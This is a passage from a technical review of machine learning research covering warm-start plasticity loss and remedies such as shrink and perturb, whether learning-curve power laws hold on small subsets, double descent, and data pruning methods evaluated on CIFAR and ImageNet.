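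Logistic regression is a useful control because its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training that continues long enough reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point. Its warm and cold starts performed nearly equally on all three datasets. A deep network's loss surface has many low regions that fit the training images about equally well, and the starting point can determine which one training reaches.

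Ash and Adams also varied this design. When the first-phase subset was smaller than half the data, the gap was larger. They also saved the half-data network every five epochs and started the second phase from each saved copy. Even a few epochs on half the images lowered the final accuracy, so stopping the first phase early is not a safe way to avoid the loss.

In the third experiment, which was online, a ResNet-18 received 1,000 more CIFAR-10 images at a time. After each addition, one version continued training from its previous weights and another started again from random ones. The continuing version trained much faster but was less accurate, and the accuracy gap grew substantially as more images arrived. The same pattern appeared with a different type of network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

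They also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates to see whether ordinary settings could remove the gap. Some warm-started networks did match the cold-started ones, but they took about as long to train as a cold start, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. People who hold this view can say that such settings work only by undoing the first phase. With plain gradient descent, strong weight decay raised accuracy to 72.7% for cold starts and 63.9% for warm starts, which left a gap of almost nine points.

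The weakest part of this evidence is the training recipe, which left even the cold-started ResNet far less accurate on CIFAR-10 than Liu and Han's. Whether a better training schedule would remove the gap is a separate dispute.

### Smaller and noisier starts

In Ash and Adams's experiments, a smaller first subset also meant fewer updates per epoch. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) removed this confound in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*. They first trained each network on 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of a dataset, using more epochs for smaller subsets. A 10% subset got 1,000 epochs and the full set got 100, which on CIFAR-10 came to about 19,500 updates in both cases. They then trained every network on the full dataset for 100 epochs.

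They also replaced between 0% and 50% of the first-phase labels with random ones, then restored the correct labels for the second phase. They did this because reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, start with little data and unreliable targets, and both improve as training continues.

The experiments used four pairs of dataset and network: MNIST with an MLP, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer, and Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16, an older 16-layer image network. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The table gives the final test accuracy for two of the pairs.

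| First-phase subset | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, 50% random labels | Tiny ImageNet, correct labels | Tiny ImageNet, 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 75% | 66% | 24% | 15% |
| 40% | 77% | 67% | 36% | 25% |
| 60% | 79% | 69% | 40% | 27% |
| 80% | 81% | 73% | 42% | 29% |
| 100% | 81% | 75% | 43% | 30% |

Cold-started networks scored 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and 43.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet result with correct labels is the strongest single piece of evidence for this view. A network first trained on 10% of the images reached only 18% after 100 epochs on the full dataset, less than half the accuracy of a network trained without that first phase.

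The effect was much smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy ranged from 45% to 51% with correct labels, and on MNIST it was 98% for every subset size. When Lee and colleagues swapped the networks, using VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, accuracy still dropped more on Tiny ImageNet, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

A smaller starting subset does not always do more harm. With 50% random labels on CIFAR-10, the network that started on 10% of the images reached higher final accuracy than those that started on 20% or 40%, perhaps because it had fewer wrong labels to memorise. With correct labels, a network first trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset still ended 2.5 points below a cold start, so a little of the loss comes from something other than missing images.

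### Trainability and generalisability

Plasticity is a network's remaining ability to learn from new data. Lee and colleagues divide it into trainability, the ability to keep lowering the training loss when new data arrives, and generalisability, the ability to do well on unseen examples after that training. Earlier work had often treated the two as one, but a network can lose generalisability and remain trainable.

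The warm-started networks reached a final training accuracy of 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 97–99% on Tiny ImageNet, whatever the subset size and label noise. On CIFAR-100 they reached 91–93%, about the same as cold-started networks. Training accuracy alone showed no sign of harm.

The distinction also implies that remedies that protect trainability should fail, such as restarting inactive units or penalising weights that drift far from their initial values. Lee and colleagues tested four such methods after the harshest first phase, which used 10% of the images and 50% random labels. On CIFAR-10, the plain warm start scored 70.4%, and the four methods scored between 67.8% and 70.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, one of them raised training accuracy from 97.2% to 99.7%, but test accuracy only from 11.5% to 11.8%.

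Trainability may still matter in other settings. Lee and colleagues note that earlier studies that found a loss of trainability often used much smaller networks and trained them for longer on a sequence of changing tasks. In the subset-then-all experiment, however, the damage appears almost entirely on the test set.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy that keeps part of what the network learned in the first phase. It works as follows:

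1. Train the network on the data available so far.
2. When new data arrives, multiply every weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1 (shrink).
3. Add a small random number to every weight (perturb).
4. Train on all the data from there.

For each weight θ, steps 2 and 3 amount to

θ_new = λ·θ_old + p

where p is random noise with an average of zero. In practice, Ash and Adams took the noise from a freshly initialised network and scaled it down, because different layers start with weights of different sizes. With λ = 1 and no noise, the procedure is an ordinary warm start. With λ = 0, only the random weights remain, so it is a cold start.

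Shrinking the weights of a simple network leaves every prediction unchanged. Most image networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ, so ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). In a network with L layers and no other components, multiplying every weight by λ therefore multiplies all the class scores by λ^L, which doesn't change which class has the highest score.

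Shrinking the weights does lower the network's confidence. Suppose a three-layer network gives three classes the scores 5, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 95%, 5% and 1%. With λ = 0.6, the scores are multiplied by 0.6³ = 0.216, which gives 1.08, 0.43 and 0, and the probabilities become 54%, 28% and 18%. The top answer is the same, but if it is right, the loss on that example rises from 0.06 to 0.62, so the network again has something to learn from images it had already fitted. After an ordinary warm start, the new images produce much larger gradients than the old ones. Ash and Adams think the method works because shrinking brings the two closer together.

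Real networks also have biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) and batch normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers), so the proof doesn't cover them exactly. In tests on CIFAR-10, an MLP with biases lost accuracy only when λ was below 0.6, and a ResNet lost accuracy only with extreme shrinking.

In the online test with 1,000 new images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as a cold start at every stage and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than a cold start and were still faster. Shrinking and noise together also work better than noise alone. In a separate test with half the images and then all of them, noise without shrinking raised warm-start accuracy from 50.8% to 54.4% at best, compared with 55.2% for a cold start, and the run took 165 minutes, compared with 34 for the cold start. Shrinking only the last layer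 did not help.

Lee and colleagues tested a version that replaces the noise with the network's initial weights. Each new weight was 20% of the trained value plus 80% of the initial one. The table shows test accuracy after their harshest first phase.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 70.4% | 44.2% | 11.5% |
| Warm start, tuned weight decay | 73.5% | 45.7% | 22.1% |
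| Warm start, augmentation | 84.0% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Warm start, shrink and perturb | 77.1% | 46.7% | 22.9% |
| Warm start, all three | 91.0% | 53.6% | 37.6% |
| Cold start | 83.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| Cold start, augmentation | 92.4% | 55.5% | 46.3% |

After this harsher start, shrink and perturb recovered about half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a third on Tiny ImageNet. With augmentation, the warm start was still 8.4 points behind an augmented cold start on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy of 84.0% made up the full loss only relative to a cold start without augmentation, which helps cold starts too. Combining all three methods reduced the 8.4-point gap to 1.4 points, but 8.7 points remained on Tiny ImageNet.

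Since resetting weights also discards useful information, Lee and colleagues proposed a gentler method called Hare and Tortoise. One copy of the network, the Hare, trains as usual. The other, the Tortoise, is a running average that moves 0.1% of the way towards the Hare's weights after each update. Every ten epochs, the Hare restarts from the Tortoise's weights. With weight decay and augmentation, this beat a cold start on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, where the harm was greatest, shrink and perturb worked better.

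The harm is lasting in the sense that it survives ordinary training on the full dataset, but these resets can remove much of it, and sometimes all, with a simple change to the weights.

### Later remedies

A remedy can raise warm-start accuracy by repairing the harm from the first phase or by improving training in general, as augmentation partly does. Only the repair is evidence about this view. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by also applying the remedy to a cold start, where only a general improvement would raise accuracy.

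Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, made this comparison for dropout, a common regulariser that switches off random units during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on 10% of CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it for 100. Dropout improved the warm start by 10.9 points and the cold start by 10.1, so it closed the gap between them by less than a point. Their explanation is that dropout in effect trains many smaller networks inside the large one, and each of them suffers the same harm.

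Their alternative, AID, lets a positive input through a unit with probability p during training and a negative one with probability 1 − p. This is ReLU when p = 1, while at p = 0.5 it treats both signs alike and the unit is linear on average. Earlier studies had found that networks with only linear units keep their plasticity, so AID is meant to make an ordinary network somewhat more linear. In the CIFAR-100 test, Park and colleagues report 3.3 points for AID and 10.9 for the ordinary network. These figures seem to be the remaining gap between cold and warm starts, though the paper's wording is unclear.

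They then split datasets into ten parts and added one part at a time. AID was more accurate throughout than the other methods, including resetting all the weights to random values at every stage. But AID is also a strong general regulariser. When they trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-100 in one phase, it scored 69.0% with AID, 65.1% with dropout and 58.1% with neither. AID's lead over a fully reset network trained without AID therefore doesn't show how much harm it repaired.

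Soft weight rescaling has the same problem. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, start from the finding that weights tend to keep growing during training, which makes a network harder to change. Their method shrinks the weights a little after every update instead of once between phases. For each layer, it multiplies the weights W by

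c = (λ·‖W_initial‖ + (1 − λ)·‖W‖) / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Here λ is the fraction of the distance back to the initial size that the layer moves at each update. If a layer started at size 10 and has grown to 20, λ = 0.1 brings it down to 19. The values that worked best were often much smaller, such as 0.001.

The method also extends Ash and Adams's argument about unchanged predictions to networks with biases. Earlier layers have already shrunk each layer's inputs, so the method multiplies that layer's biases by the factors of all the layers up to and including it. This keeps the biases in proportion to the weighted inputs, so the final scores all change by the same factor and the predictions stay the same. Oh and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that accuracy stayed exactly the same after this shrinking and fell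 when they ignored the rule for biases.

They trained several networks on half of a dataset for 100 epochs and then on all of it for another 100. With VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, weight decay gave no benefit, while soft weight rescaling did better than shrink and perturb, the best of the other methods. But the cold-started network in this comparison had no regularisation, and rescaling also helps in ordinary one-phase training, where it raised VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 39.1% to 43.5%, and from 41.3% to 52.2% when they lowered the learning rate during training.

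The most recent of these methods, by Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, addresses a practical difficulty with shrink and perturb, which is choosing λ. Too little shrinking leaves the harm in place, and too much throws away what the network has learned. FIRE replaces this choice with an optimisation problem. For each weight matrix W, it looks for the matrix V that is closest to W, measured by the sum of squared differences, among all those that satisfy

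VᵀV = I

where I is the identity matrix. A matrix that satisfies this condition does not stretch any direction more than another, which is a good property for weights at the start of training. The solution is V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). It keeps the directions that W has learned and makes the amount of stretching equal. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and shrinks another by 0.2 becomes one that leaves both at 1.

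Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, so FIRE approximates it. It scales W down to a size of 1 and then repeats the step X ← 1.5X − 0.5·X·XᵀX. Each step turns a stretch of s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Han and colleagues used five to ten steps and then multiplied each layer by a fixed factor to restore a suitable scale.

They tested FIRE after a first phase of training on 10% of the data, using the same three harder pairs of dataset and network as Lee and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, FIRE was more accurate than every other method tested, including shrink and perturb. On CIFAR-100 with the vision transformer, it was about level with shrink and perturb and behind DASH, a method that shrinks weights according to how well they align with the gradient. Resetting VGG-16 took 0.002 seconds with shrink and perturb, 0.06 seconds with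 FIRE and 69 seconds with DASH.

Han and colleagues also tested language models, where the case for lasting harm is weaker. They trained a small GPT model, with about 0.1 billion weights, on text from Wikipedia and then on a mixture of that text and a larger collection of web pages. As this view predicts, a longer first phase led to a higher loss on held-out text in the second, and FIRE prevented most of this increase. But a cold start, which was usually the safe choice in the image experiments, did no better here than an ordinary warm start, even after the longest first phase. Discarding the first phase therefore did this model at least as much harm as it removed.

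## Does the power law hold for small subsets?

If a power law held at every size, a researcher could measure a network's error at two large training set sizes and calculate how much accuracy the network would lose if trained on any smaller subset. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (Zhouluo, 2026) reports accuracies that can be used to test this. It trained seven networks on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, and on the same numbers of images from CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 100 epochs, without augmentation or weight decay.

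Zhouluo did not fit a power law, but a power law with an error floor of zero can be drawn through the errors at 30,000 and 50,000 images and extended down to 5,000. The table compares these forecasts with the measured errors for five of the networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10, forecast | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-100, forecast | CIFAR-100, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
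| AlexNet | 51.7% | 44.3% | 108.1% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.3% | 36.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.6% | 39.1% | 94.9% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.2% | 40.9% | 81.7% | 83.1% |

The forecasts for ResNet-18 are within a point on both datasets. Those for ResNet-50 are 12 and 14 points too high, and the forecast for ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 is 9 points too low. The forecast for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is above 100%, which is impossible. A floor above zero would raise every forecast, making those for AlexNet and ResNet-50 less accurate.

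Noise explains some of this. Zhouluo ran each experiment once and reported the best test accuracy at any epoch. Extending a line from two neighbouring sizes also magnifies small differences. One more point of error at 30,000 images would raise ResNet-18's CIFAR-100 forecast from 73% to 80%. A fit to many sizes, with several runs at each, would be more reliable.

But AlexNet's curve on CIFAR-100 got steeper as the training set grew, and noise probably doesn't explain that. Its slope on a log-log plot was 0.06 between 5,000 and 10,000 images, about 0.18 between 10,000 and 30,000, and 0.28 between 30,000 and 50,000. A power law never gets steeper on such a plot, with or without a positive floor, so it cannot produce this curve. The curve probably starts out shallow because 5,000 images give only 50 per class, which left AlexNet close to the region where a network does little better than guessing.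 A steepening curve can also push a fitted floor below zero, which may explain the −2.2% floor in Hoiem and colleagues' fit for a ResNet-50.

Larger networks lost more accuracy on small subsets. On CIFAR-10, cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 5,000 lowered accuracy by about 22 points for ResNet-18 and about 27 for ResNet-152. ResNet-152 was slightly more accurate than ResNet-18 when trained on all the images but 5 points less accurate when trained on a tenth of them. As with Meir and colleagues' networks, someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the small subset would have chosen the one that was less accurate on the full set.

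### Where the law starts

Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, found a clearer starting point for the power law, at 900 images, or 100 per class. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of nine crops and weeds, which a robot had taken against a blue background and labelled automatically. They trained five networks at each subset size, from 90 images to 90,000, and found the starting point by inspecting the plot of the errors. Hestness and colleagues had put the edge of the guessing region on ImageNet at about 25 images per class, so the starting point evidently varies with the task, the network and the way a researcher defines it.

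Between 900 and 9,000 images, the exponent for the error was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for the same measure on ImageNet. Beck and colleagues suspect that their task is easier because plants of one species look alike, the background is plain and the labels are almost all correct. When they replaced 5% of the labels with wrong ones, the exponent fell by 0.24, to about 0.38, so halving the error would take about six times as much data instead of three times as much. A forecast based on clean labels would therefore be wrong for noisy ones.

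They also trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which cut the trainable weights from 23.5 million to 18,000. This network did better on small subsets, but the one trained from random weights overtook it at about 9,000 images. Power laws fitted to small subsets can predict such a crossing only if both learning curves have already entered the power-law region.

### Curves that rise or bend the wrong way

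A learning curve is well-behaved if the error never rises with more data and each extra example reduces it by no more than the one before. Mohr and van Rijn (2022) concluded in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* that most curves are well-behaved and that the exceptions appear mainly in deep learning.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested whether the power law holds for small subsets using the Learning Curves Database 1.1, which contains curves for 32 learners (training algorithms with fixed settings) on 265 datasets. The data is tabular, so each example is a row of values, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Training set sizes start at 16 examples, with eight sizes for every doubling, four times as many as in the previous version of the database. They repeated every measurement on 25 different splits of the data.

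They used two tests:

- To find a rise, they looked for the pair of sizes at which the larger training set had the most extra error. They then checked with a paired t-test whether the rise was larger than chance would produce.
- To find a bend in the wrong direction, they drew a straight line between the errors at two sizes and checked whether the error at a size in between was significantly above it. For example, if the error is 40% at 100 examples and 20% at 300, the line gives 30% at 200, so a measured error of 38% there is a violation of 8 points.

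Searching many pairs of sizes for the largest rise will turn up some rises by chance, so the researchers divided their 5% significance level by the number of possible pairs, or of possible triples in the second test. A curve from 16 to 1,024 examples has 49 sizes and 1,176 pairs, so a rise must be significant at about the 0.00004 level. This correction is strict, and a slightly less cautious one raised the share of curves classed as ill-behaved from about 15% to 19%.

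With unscaled inputs, 14.9% of the curves were ill-behaved on a curated set of 72 datasets and 15.4% on all 265. On the curated set, 9.9% of curves rose somewhere and 11.5% bent the wrong way. By the same tests, 8.1% of curves were ill-behaved in the older database, which had fewer training set sizes. Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with four constants to each curve, and the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves that rose as for those that did not.

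The share of ill-behaved curves varied greatly between learners.

| Learner | Type | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet | Neural network for tables | 74.3% |
| MLP | Simple neural network | 27.9% |
| RealMLP | MLP with carefully chosen default settings | 5.3% |
| TabPFN v2 | Neural network pretrained for small tables | 1.5% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | Older non-neural classifier | 58.1% |
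| Linear discriminant analysis | Straight boundaries between classes | 37.7% |
| Random forest | Vote among many decision trees | 3.0% |

The four neural networks produced between a quarter and a third of all the ill-behaved curves, and TabNet alone produced about two-thirds of those. RealMLP and TabPFN were among the most regular learners in the database, so the result does not show that neural networks in general have irregular curves. However, those two had an advantage in the comparison because their developers had used some of the same datasets to design them. Most of TabNet's violations were bends, where the error stayed high and then fell suddenly. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings suit large datasets, and it did perform well on those.

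The 15% figure also gives little information about the size of the violations. The tests marked 69% of the curves on the curated datasets as ill-behaved for a baseline that always predicts the most common class, although 74% were practically flat. Yan and colleagues left this baseline out of their totals, but it shows that a rise can be statistically significant yet too small to matter for forecasting accuracy.

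### Double descent in the number of examples

One cause of rising error is well understood. As the training set grows, the test error can climb to a peak near the largest number of examples that the model can fit, then fall again. Researchers call this sample-wise double descent, or peaking.

Suppose a model predicts a label by multiplying the input by a single weight. The true weight is 1, so each label is the input plus noise. If the only training example has an input of 0.1 and noise of 0.5, its label is 0.6, and the weight that fits it exactly is 0.6/0.1 = 6. This is far from 1 because dividing by a small input magnifies the noise. Adding a second example, with an input of 1 and a label of 1, lowers the best-fitting weight to 1.05.

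With many weights, the same thing happens when the number of examples, n, is about equal to the number of weights, d. Some combination of inputs then usually varies very little across the examples, and fitting every label requires dividing by that small variation. With far fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and the smallest of them limits the effect of the noise. With far more examples, every combination varies enough for the noise to average out.

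For linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs, one can calculate the average squared test error exactly. If the noise has variance σ² and the squares of the true weights add up to 1, the error is

σ² + (1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1

σ² + σ²·d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1

In the table, d = 100 and σ² = 0.25. The last column gives approximate errors with ridge regularisation, which adds 25 times the sum of the squared weights to the total squared error on the training set.

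| Training examples | Error without regularisation | Error with the ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 2.85 | 0.68 |
| 110 | 3.03 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.25, so without regularisation the model trained on 90 examples does worse than that. The penalty removes the peak because it discourages large weights. In the example with one weight, a penalty of 0.1w² reduces the fitted weight from 6 to about 0.55.

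Viering and Loog trace the effect to a linear classifier studied in 1989, and they warn that the result is very sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Yan and colleagues also found the effect in real data, where the peaks for linear discriminant analysis occurred when the number of training examples was close to the number of input features.

The peaks in their MLP curves came from the way the software split the training set into batches. At certain sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples (401 examples in batches of 200 leave one over), which disturbed the training. The peaks disappeared when the researchers standardised the inputs, rescaling each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

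Double descent is unlikely to explain the accuracy that image networks lose when trained on CIFAR-10 subsets. Even the MLP in Zhouluo's study, the smallest of the seven networks, fitted more than 97.5% of the 50,000 training images, so these networks have more capacity than they need to fit any subset. Every network's test accuracy rose at each step from 5,000 images to 50,000, though five sizes are too few to rule out a narrow peak in test error between them. But when the MLP's training set grew from 5,000 images to 10,000, its test loss at the most accurate epoch rose from 4.0 to 6.6, even though accuracy improved by 4 points. A power law can therefore appear to fit accuracy when the loss on the same networks does not follow one.

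### Rival formulas

Viering and Loog object that many studies of deep networks accept the power law because the points look straight on a log-log plot. Hestness and colleagues did not compare it with any other formula or report how well it fitted, and Viering and Loog make similar remarks about Kaplan and colleagues. They also point out that the curves deviated from the law unless the networks were heavily tuned at each size, as Hestness and colleagues did. They regard later results that span many orders of magnitude as somewhat stronger evidence, but consider the power law no more than a good candidate.

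A straight-looking plot is weak evidence for a power law. In Zhouluo's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both a power law and a logarithm (error = A − B·log n) fit the errors at 10,000 and 50,000 images.

| Training images | Power law | Logarithm | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.8% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| 20,000 | 20.2% | 21.1% | 20.5% |
| 30,000 | 17.4% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| 500,000 | 6.1% | −2.4% | Not available |

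The power law and the logarithm both come within 0.6 points of the measured error between 10,000 and 50,000 images. At 5,000 images, both underestimate the error, but the power law is closer. The logarithm predicts a negative error at 500,000 images, so it cannot hold for all training set sizes, although the results between 10,000 and 50,000 images could not have revealed this.

Other formulas have also fitted better than a power law in direct comparisons. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. That study compared the formulas only at the training-set sizes used to fit them, so it didn't test how well they extrapolate. Another study they review found that a power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. They also give a case where the error is exactly exponential. If two equally common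 classes are far enough apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fails only when every training example belongs to the other class. With n training examples, its error is therefore 2^(−n), which falls much faster than any power law.

In contrast, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) states that deep networks' learning curves have an extensive power-law region, with an exponent that depends mainly on the data and is smaller for more complex datasets. Valle-Pérez and Louis trained 19 network designs on five image datasets at a range of sizes, and their theory could estimate the exponents for different datasets. This supports the power law for the middle of the curve. But the earlier studies they cite for the power-law region include those of Hestness and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues, which Viering and Loog criticise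 for lacking a comparison.

### Tuning at every size

Supporters of the power law can reply that most irregular curves come from using the same settings at every training-set size, instead of tuning again at each size as Viering and Loog recommend. Several results support this. The right penalty removes the double-descent peak, and Viering and Loog report a proof that, in some cases, optimal tuning guarantees that error never rises as the training set grows. On Yan and colleagues' 72 curated datasets, standardising the inputs cut the MLP's share of ill-behaved curves from 29% to 7%. The share was 5% for RealMLP, which has carefully chosen default settings.

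The reply does not cover every case, though. On all 265 datasets, standardising cut the MLP's share only from 28% to 17% and made no real difference to linear discriminant analysis. Viering and Loog describe learners whose error rises with more data and never recovers, because they minimise a loss that does not match the error rate and they cannot represent the right answer. A different penalty may not help these learners. In some problems, regularisation made the rises worse. Yan and colleagues have not tested whether their ill-behaved curves survive full tuning, since the untuned database already took 800,000 hours of processor time.

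Viering and Loog describe a method that, with high probability, keeps the error from rising as training data is added. It replaces a model with one trained on more data only if the new model is significantly better on held-out examples. But the error may fall more slowly with this method, and a curve that never rises need not follow a power law.

Tuning is also least reliable on the smallest subsets, where it matters most. Beck and colleagues held out a fifth of each subset to decide when to stop training, which is only 180 images when the subset has 900. If a network's true error is 30%, an estimate from 180 images is typically off by about 3.4 percentage points, so a researcher will often pick a setting that isn't the best. Some of the irregularity at small sizes would therefore remain even with a thorough search.

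To settle whether the power law holds for small subsets, researchers would need learning curves that span at least three orders of magnitude, from a few images per class to thousands. At each size, they would retune the learning rate, weight decay, training length and network size using only images from that subset, and repeat the run on many random subsets. They would then fit the power law, with and without a floor, to the middle of each curve, along with exponential, logarithmic and four-constant formulas, and compare how well each formula predicts the results at the smaller and larger sizes left out of the fit.

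This is feasible for CIFAR-10. With eight sizes per doubling and the same number of epochs at each size, training one network at every size from 50 to 50,000 images takes about as much compute as 12 runs on the full dataset. Repeating this 25 times for each of 20 combinations of settings would take the equivalent of about 6,000 full runs. Sizes up to 5,000 images, where forecasts are least reliable, would account for about 600 of those.

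## Can a chosen subset match the full dataset?

Where a power law holds, it describes random subsets. If much of a dataset is redundant, someone who could identify the redundant examples could remove them and lose less accuracy than by removing the same number at random. This is called data pruning, and researchers often call the remaining subset a coreset. A carefully chosen tenth of ImageNet would do no better than a random tenth if only the number of examples mattered, but it would do almost as well as the full dataset if only variety mattered and it still covered nearly every kind of image.

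A typical pruning experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on the full dataset and record how it does on each training example.
2. Turn each record into a score, such as how difficult the example was.
3. Keep a fraction of the examples according to their scores.
4. Train a new network from random weights on the kept examples, and compare it with one trained on everything and one trained on a random subset of the same size.

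Comparing a chosen subset with a random one matters because removing images at random often lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, Cho, Shin and colleagues report that a ResNet-34 reached 73.1% test accuracy when trained on all of ImageNet and 72.2% when trained on a random 70% of it. A pruning method could therefore remove 30% of the images, lose less than a percentage point of accuracy and still be no better than random selection.

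### How researchers score examples

Many scores measure how difficult an example is. One of the best known, EL2N, is the length of the vector of a network's errors on an example early in training. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.7 and two wrong classes 0.2 and 0.1, the errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37. Researchers average it over about ten networks, each trained for about ten epochs. The forgetting score counts how often a network gets an example right and later gets it wrong again. Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the probability a network gives the right class fluctuates between epochs.

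A method that scores each example separately and keeps the highest scorers can keep two nearly identical images, because they get nearly identical scores. Coverage methods instead compare examples with each other. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* defines coverage as the share of the data within a fixed distance of some kept example. K-center greedy, a coverage method, repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything it has kept. It ignores difficulty, so it can keep many images the network learns little from.

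Several recent methods combine the two ideas. CCS sorts examples into bins by difficulty and draws the same number from each bin. D2 Pruning picks the example with the highest score, lowers the scores of its neighbours and repeats. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, treat selection as one optimisation problem, which they call InfoMax. They look for the subset with the largest

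(sum of the scores) − α × (sum of the similarities between kept examples)

where α, usually 0.3, sets how strongly the method avoids near-duplicates.

### Why selection could beat the power law

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues make the main theoretical argument for pruning in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). They point out that lowering the error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much randomly chosen data, and they argue that a few well-chosen examples could lower it just as much.

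A chosen subset can match the full dataset in a simple case where each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the right label changes from "no" to "yes" at some unknown point. A learner puts its boundary halfway between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes". With n random examples, its average error is about 1/(2n), a power law with an exponent of 1. Only the two examples next to the boundary affect its position, so training on those two alone gives the same error.

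In the same case, keeping a fixed fraction of the examples lowers the error only by a constant factor compared with a random subset of the same size. Keeping the hardest tenth of n examples leaves m = n/10, and the error is still 1/(2n), or 1/(20m). This is a tenth of the error from m random examples, but it also falls in proportion to 1/m. To make the error fall faster than this power law, one has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool (the data one chooses from) grows.

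Sorscher and colleagues derived this result for a perceptron, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, learns from them. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary between the teacher's two labels, and the hardest examples have the smallest margins. When the student trains on a fixed fraction of the hardest examples, its error at first falls exponentially as the number kept grows, then returns to the power law. If the best fraction is chosen for each pool size, the error keeps falling at least exponentially.

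However, the error from training on the whole pool falls only in proportion to 1/n, so an exponentially small error requires an exponentially large pool unless a subset does better than the pool it came from. Selection saves training time, but researchers still have to collect the whole pool.

### Easy examples when data is scarce, hard ones when it is plentiful

The theory also gives a rule: keep the easy examples if the pool is small and the hard ones if it is large.

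The case for easy examples is clearest with a simple student whose weights are the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Each example adds its margin in the teacher's direction and random noise in all other directions. The noise is about equally large for easy and hard examples, but easy examples have larger margins, so they give a much clearer signal. When the student trains on as many examples as it has weights, its error is about 29% with random examples, 14% with the easiest tenth of a larger pool and 48% with the hardest tenth, compared with 50% for guessing.

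With plentiful data, a student that fits every example learns mostly from those near the boundary. Each example rules out the weights that would mislabel it. Once the student's weights point in roughly the right direction, nearly all the remaining candidates agree on the easy examples, so these rule out almost nothing. The candidates still disagree about examples near the boundary, so those rule out more.

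Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on parts of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N. They also report signs of exponential scaling on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, most of the ten scores they compared on ImageNet did poorly, and the best ones took a lot of computation. They proposed a score that needs less computation and no labels. It groups images by their embeddings and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard.

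### Results on ImageNet

The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-34 trained on subsets of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Training on all of them gives 73.1%. DUAL is Cho and colleagues' method, and the last column is a version of InfoMax that uses no labels.

| Share kept | Random | Hardest only (EL2N) | DUAL, with easy examples | InfoMax | InfoMax, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 72.8% |
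| 50% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 48.8% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 31.2% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 64.9% |
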